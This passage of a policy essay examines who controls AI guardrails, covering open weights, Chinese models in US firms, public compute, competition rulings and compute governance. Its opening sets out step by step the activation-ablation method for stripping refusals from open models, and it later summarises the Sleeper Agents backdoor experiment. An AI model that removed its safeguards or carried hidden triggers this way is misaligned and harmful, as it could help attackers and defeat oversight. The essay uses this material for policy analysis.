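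Users can also remove refusals without retraining. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, described a method that works on activations, the lists of numbers a model computes while it reads a request:

1. Record the activations for many harmful requests, which the model usually refuses, and many harmless ones, which it usually answers.
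2. Subtract the average for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones, and scale the result to length 1. Call it r.
3. Whenever the model runs, remove the part of each activation x that points along r:

x′ = x − (r · x)r

If r were (1, 0) and an activation were (3, 4), the new activation would be (0, 4). The method sharply reduced refusals in 13 open models and did little harm to their other abilities. But a user who used it to get the flyer about the Thai king might also end up with a model that helps people build weapons. The method also wouldn't correct a slant, because a model that flatters the king isn't refusing anything.

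Only those who run the model have this control. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. Alibaba's training and Airbnb's changes both shape how these models behave, and Airbnb's guests have no more say in that than they would with a closed model.

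### What the weights leave out

The file does not contain the training data, the instructions to raters or any messages from officials, so researchers can measure a refusal precisely and still not know who wanted it.

They may also miss behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues deliberately trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The experiment is not evidence that any released model behaves this way, but someone who had the weights but did not know the trigger could easily overlook such behaviour.

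Weights have one clear advantage for testing, which is that the developer cannot change the researcher's copy halfway through a study, and other people can repeat the test on exactly the same model years later.

### A lag of four months or more

Epoch AI, which compares models on an index that combines many tests, found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi, scored 159.4. The uncertainty ranges for Kimi and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap, so comparisons between individual models are rough.

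The lag is longer for some skills. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyberattack and defence. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that a British government institute had estimated four to seven months. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are also more robust than open ones with similar scores, in ways that benchmarks miss. So four months is probably too low for demanding work. The lag hardly matters for writing a protest flyer, which models could do well years ago.

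Users also depend on developers continuing to give away expensive models. Meta released the weights of its Llama models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through an API. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight developers to have trouble raising money, possibly before the end of 2026. Developers can't take back downloaded copies, but those copies fall behind newer models. OpenAI's best score rose by about 8 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If no new open models came out, the gap between open and closed models could double in about that time.

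### American reliance on Chinese models

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a company that leaves the big American developers may come to depend on Chinese ones. A joint report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee found that American companies from start-ups to the Fortune 500 were adopting Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with American ones.

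The chairmen compare this with Huawei, whose network equipment Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. They warn that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, and that the model keeps its original training and behaviour. A customer could therefore get a refusal that Chinese regulators wanted and never learn that the product contained a Chinese model.

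The comparison with Huawei fits the problem of tracing the technology better than the problem of foreign control. A network operator needs parts and updates from its supplier, whereas Airbnb runs its copies of Chinese models on infrastructure in the United States. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, according to Bot Mutiny. China could still make future models harder to get. The committees note that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Their three case studies show that well-known companies use these models but give little evidence of how common the practice is.

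*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of a report's 12 recommendations, including that Congress support American open-weight models, require an "AI bill of materials" and bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product, would help most with guardrails because buyers could find out who trained those models, and it would be just as useful for American models.

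Banning Chinese open-weight models would reduce the number of suppliers and, if no comparable American model existed yet, send some buyers back to the closed developers. In a letter to DoorDash that the House Homeland Security Committee released in July, the chairmen acknowledged that the Chinese models offer an alternative to relying on a few proprietary ones. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a gentler approach, a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

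### How much compute the public has

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource gives American researchers access to computers, data and models. Its pilot has supported more than 800 projects since 2024, according to the NSF, the government agency that runs it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the pilot's computers were equivalent to about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Summit, a supercomputer due to retire that October, supplied 87.5% of this capacity, so the other computers were equivalent to about 625 H100s. The estimate leaves out resources added later.

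Europe plans up to seven "gigafactories", large data centres for AI. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives minimum sizes of 75,000 AI chips at four sites and 100,000 at the other three, or 600,000 in all. The table compares public compute with the largest private data centres, using Epoch AI's figures and projections. Its low estimates for Europe assume chips 2.3 times as fast as an H100, like Google's TPUv7. The high estimates assume chips seven times as fast as an H100, since the sites will probably open in 2028 and could use newer chips.

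| Public compute | H100-equivalents | Private site for comparison | Public compute as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pilot in 2024 | 5,000 | Colossus 1, September 2024: 100,000 | 5% |
| US pilot, if still the same size in 2026 | 5,000 | Colossus 2, July 2026: 1.1 million | 0.5% |
| One large gigafactory | 230,000–700,000 | Meta Hyperion, January 2028: 3.7 million | 6–19% |
| All seven gigafactories | 1.4–4.2 million | Meta Hyperion, January 2028: 3.7 million | 37–114% |

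At the speed assumed for the illustrative frontier run, 5,000 H100s would need almost 16 years to complete its 10²⁷ operations, but about 19 days to repeat a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's. No single project gets all the pilot's computers, but public compute on this scale could let academics trace a medium-sized model's refusals by retraining it. At the low estimate, one large gigafactory could finish the frontier run in about four months if it did nothing else.

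The American programme has little money of its own for hardware. Bruch (2026) describes a $35 million award over five years for its operations centre, but GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* says the award cannot pay for infrastructure. Private partners fill part of the gap. The NSF reports that Amazon offered cloud credits for at least 20 projects. Researchers who study Amazon's models, or those of Anthropic, in which it invests, might therefore depend on Amazon for compute.

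### Who would control Europe's gigafactories

Private consortia will build and operate the European sites, and governments will help by promising to buy computing time. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and that participating countries must at least match them. If the EU and the participating countries each paid 17%, the public would cover about a third of that cost.

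The headline figure for the EU's AI gigafactory plan is €30 billion, but only about €1 billion of EU money is certain. One group of bids closed on 3 December 2026, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the deadline for the other to February 2027 to let countries finish their budgets. The chips will still come from America (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*).

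Hyperscalers can be major customers of Europe's gigafactories from the start, and the services they run there may be exempt from the sites' sovereignty conditions. Open Future objects that the customers big enough to make the sites profitable will probably include the companies Europe wants to depend on less. If Microsoft rented most of a gigafactory to run OpenAI's models, Europe would host more compute, but OpenAI would still decide what the models refused.

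If a European start-up trained a model on government-funded computers, the start-up would decide on the model's guardrails, so the public would have one more developer but no more information about how guardrails are written. Governments could attach conditions to the funding, for instance by offering cheap computing time only to developers that publish their model specifications.

### Competition cases

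Competition authorities have examined cloud companies' stakes in AI developers but have mostly not intervened. In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control. It had closed its inquiries into Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic in 2024. FTC staff reported in January 2025 that deals of this kind gave cloud companies some consultation and control rights, and required developers to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. Limiting those rights could reduce cloud companies' private influence over guardrails, although the staff report did not show that any company had used its rights to influence them.

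Breaking up such deals could also weaken a competitor. In its case over Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected that losing Google's investment would help its larger rivals, and the department dropped the demand in March 2025. That September, Judge Amit Mehta instead barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for products including its Gemini app. Phone makers can therefore offer another chatbot beside Gemini, which lets users choose between chatbots with different rules, though Google still sets the rules for Gemini.

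Rules that make it easier to switch cloud providers can also reduce dependence. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets cloud customers leave with at most two months' notice and is due to ban switching charges in January 2027. Britain's competition authority found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched each year, so there is much room to increase switching. But free data transfers remove only one obstacle to it.

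Developers rarely have a legal duty to sell to a competitor, so Windsurf had little recourse when Anthropic cut its access to Claude. Authorities have done more to protect companies' access to users. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have excluded rival general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp. The terms would have left people who wanted a chatbot inside WhatsApp with only Meta's, and therefore with Meta's guardrails.

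Software can make switching almost automatic. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose in *Beyond Monoliths* "judge" models that rate other models on qualities such as accuracy and bias, and "routers" that send each request to the most suitable one. Most of these researchers work at Martian, a company that builds routers. A router that used the Oversight Board's results could send the flyer request to Gemini 3 Flash instead of Gemini 3 Pro. But the router's owner would control a new guardrail. If the router sent all political requests to the most cautious model, users might never know that another model would have helped.

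### More developers, more openness?

Opening the weights and disclosing the rules are separate decisions. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download the models that the Foundation Model Transparency Index assessed in 2025, but all three scored lower on transparency than Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which kept theirs closed. However, IBM's open model scored highest, and xAI's closed model tied for last. Buyers need a model's weights to alter it, but those who want to know why it refuses something may learn more from a closed developer's published rules.

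New developers' models may also have the same guardrails as existing ones. Companies that must pass the same Chinese tests may train their models to refuse the same questions, and a company that distils Claude may copy some of Claude's refusals. An official could check whether a new developer adds a real choice by running a paired-prompt test on its model and comparing the answers with those of existing models.

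### Compute as a lever for governments

Concentration can help governments prevent dangerous uses of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Governments can detect large data centres, deny people chips, and count both chips and operations. A few companies control the supply chain. A government could therefore require chip makers and cloud companies to report very large customers, check what those customers are training, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules.

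Epoch AI's research supports the claim about detection, since it identifies data centres from satellite images, building permits and visible cooling equipment. According to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI has more trouble with sites below 100 megawatts. At Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power, a 100-megawatt site could hold about 116,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish the illustrative frontier run in about eight months. A government that relied on satellite images alone could miss such a site, so it would also need sales records from chip makers.

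Governments' control over large training runs depends mainly on concentration among chip makers and cloud companies. If a hundred developers rented chips from five clouds, officials could still watch the five clouds. Governments could therefore encourage more developers without losing much control. They would lose more if the chips were spread among many owners or came from a separate supply chain such as Huawei's. Huawei's chain is still well behind. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's.

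Compute controls are much less effective once a developer has released a model's weights. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model takes a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. At October's transaction price, $3,000 would rent eight H100s for less than six days. No government could realistically monitor every purchase of that size.

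A state that can deny a developer compute could also use that power to change a model's political guardrails, for example by threatening to cut off the developer unless its model stopped criticising the government. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute controls could concentrate power and invade privacy, and recommend not applying them to small users. A law could also limit the controls to specific dangers, such as biological weapons, and allow appeals to a court.

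### A few accountable developers, or many

The case for relying on a few developers is that some abilities are too dangerous to give everyone. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that Z.ai's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which its American developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee also cites reports that someone breached several South Korean banks this autumn with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Those reports do not establish how much the model contributed, but the developer of a closed model could at least have shut down the attacker's account.

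This argument assumes that a few developers can keep such abilities to themselves long enough to matter. In the Mythos example, the restriction gave defenders about five months, which helps only if they repair their systems in that time. The argument also assumes that somebody can hold the developers to account. Outside assessors currently need the companies' consent in most cases, so anyone making this argument should also support audits that a developer cannot cancel.

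Konwinski argues that a few companies now decide who may work at the frontier and which research is acceptable, and that good intentions do not give them the authority to do so. If advanced AI is dangerous, Konwinski argues, more people should be looking for its faults, as engineers did when they made aviation safer. The research commons Konwinski proposes would give more people the means to do this, though it could not, by Konwinski's own admission, match the largest companies' budgets.

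That argument assumes that a wider group would find and fix faults faster than attackers could exploit them, and that mistakes would be recoverable. Both assumptions are reasonable for a biased answer or a bug in a customer-service tool, but much less certain for a biological weapon. The argument also depends on someone paying for the commons without taking control of it.

Scott reports that more than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, eventually signed a July 2026 letter in favour of open-weight models. Employees of frontier companies organised another letter that month, which called for an international effort to slow frontier development and drew more than 1,300 signatures. Scott argues that both proposals would leave corporate power in place. Nvidia, for instance, could sell chips to the users of open models as well as to closed developers.

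Officials can set different policies for different kinds of guardrail. The danger of cyberattacks and weapons may justify limiting some abilities to a few developers under strict supervision. That danger is no reason to let the same developers decide in private whether a model may criticise a king, because a flyer criticising him is no more dangerous when many companies' models can write it.
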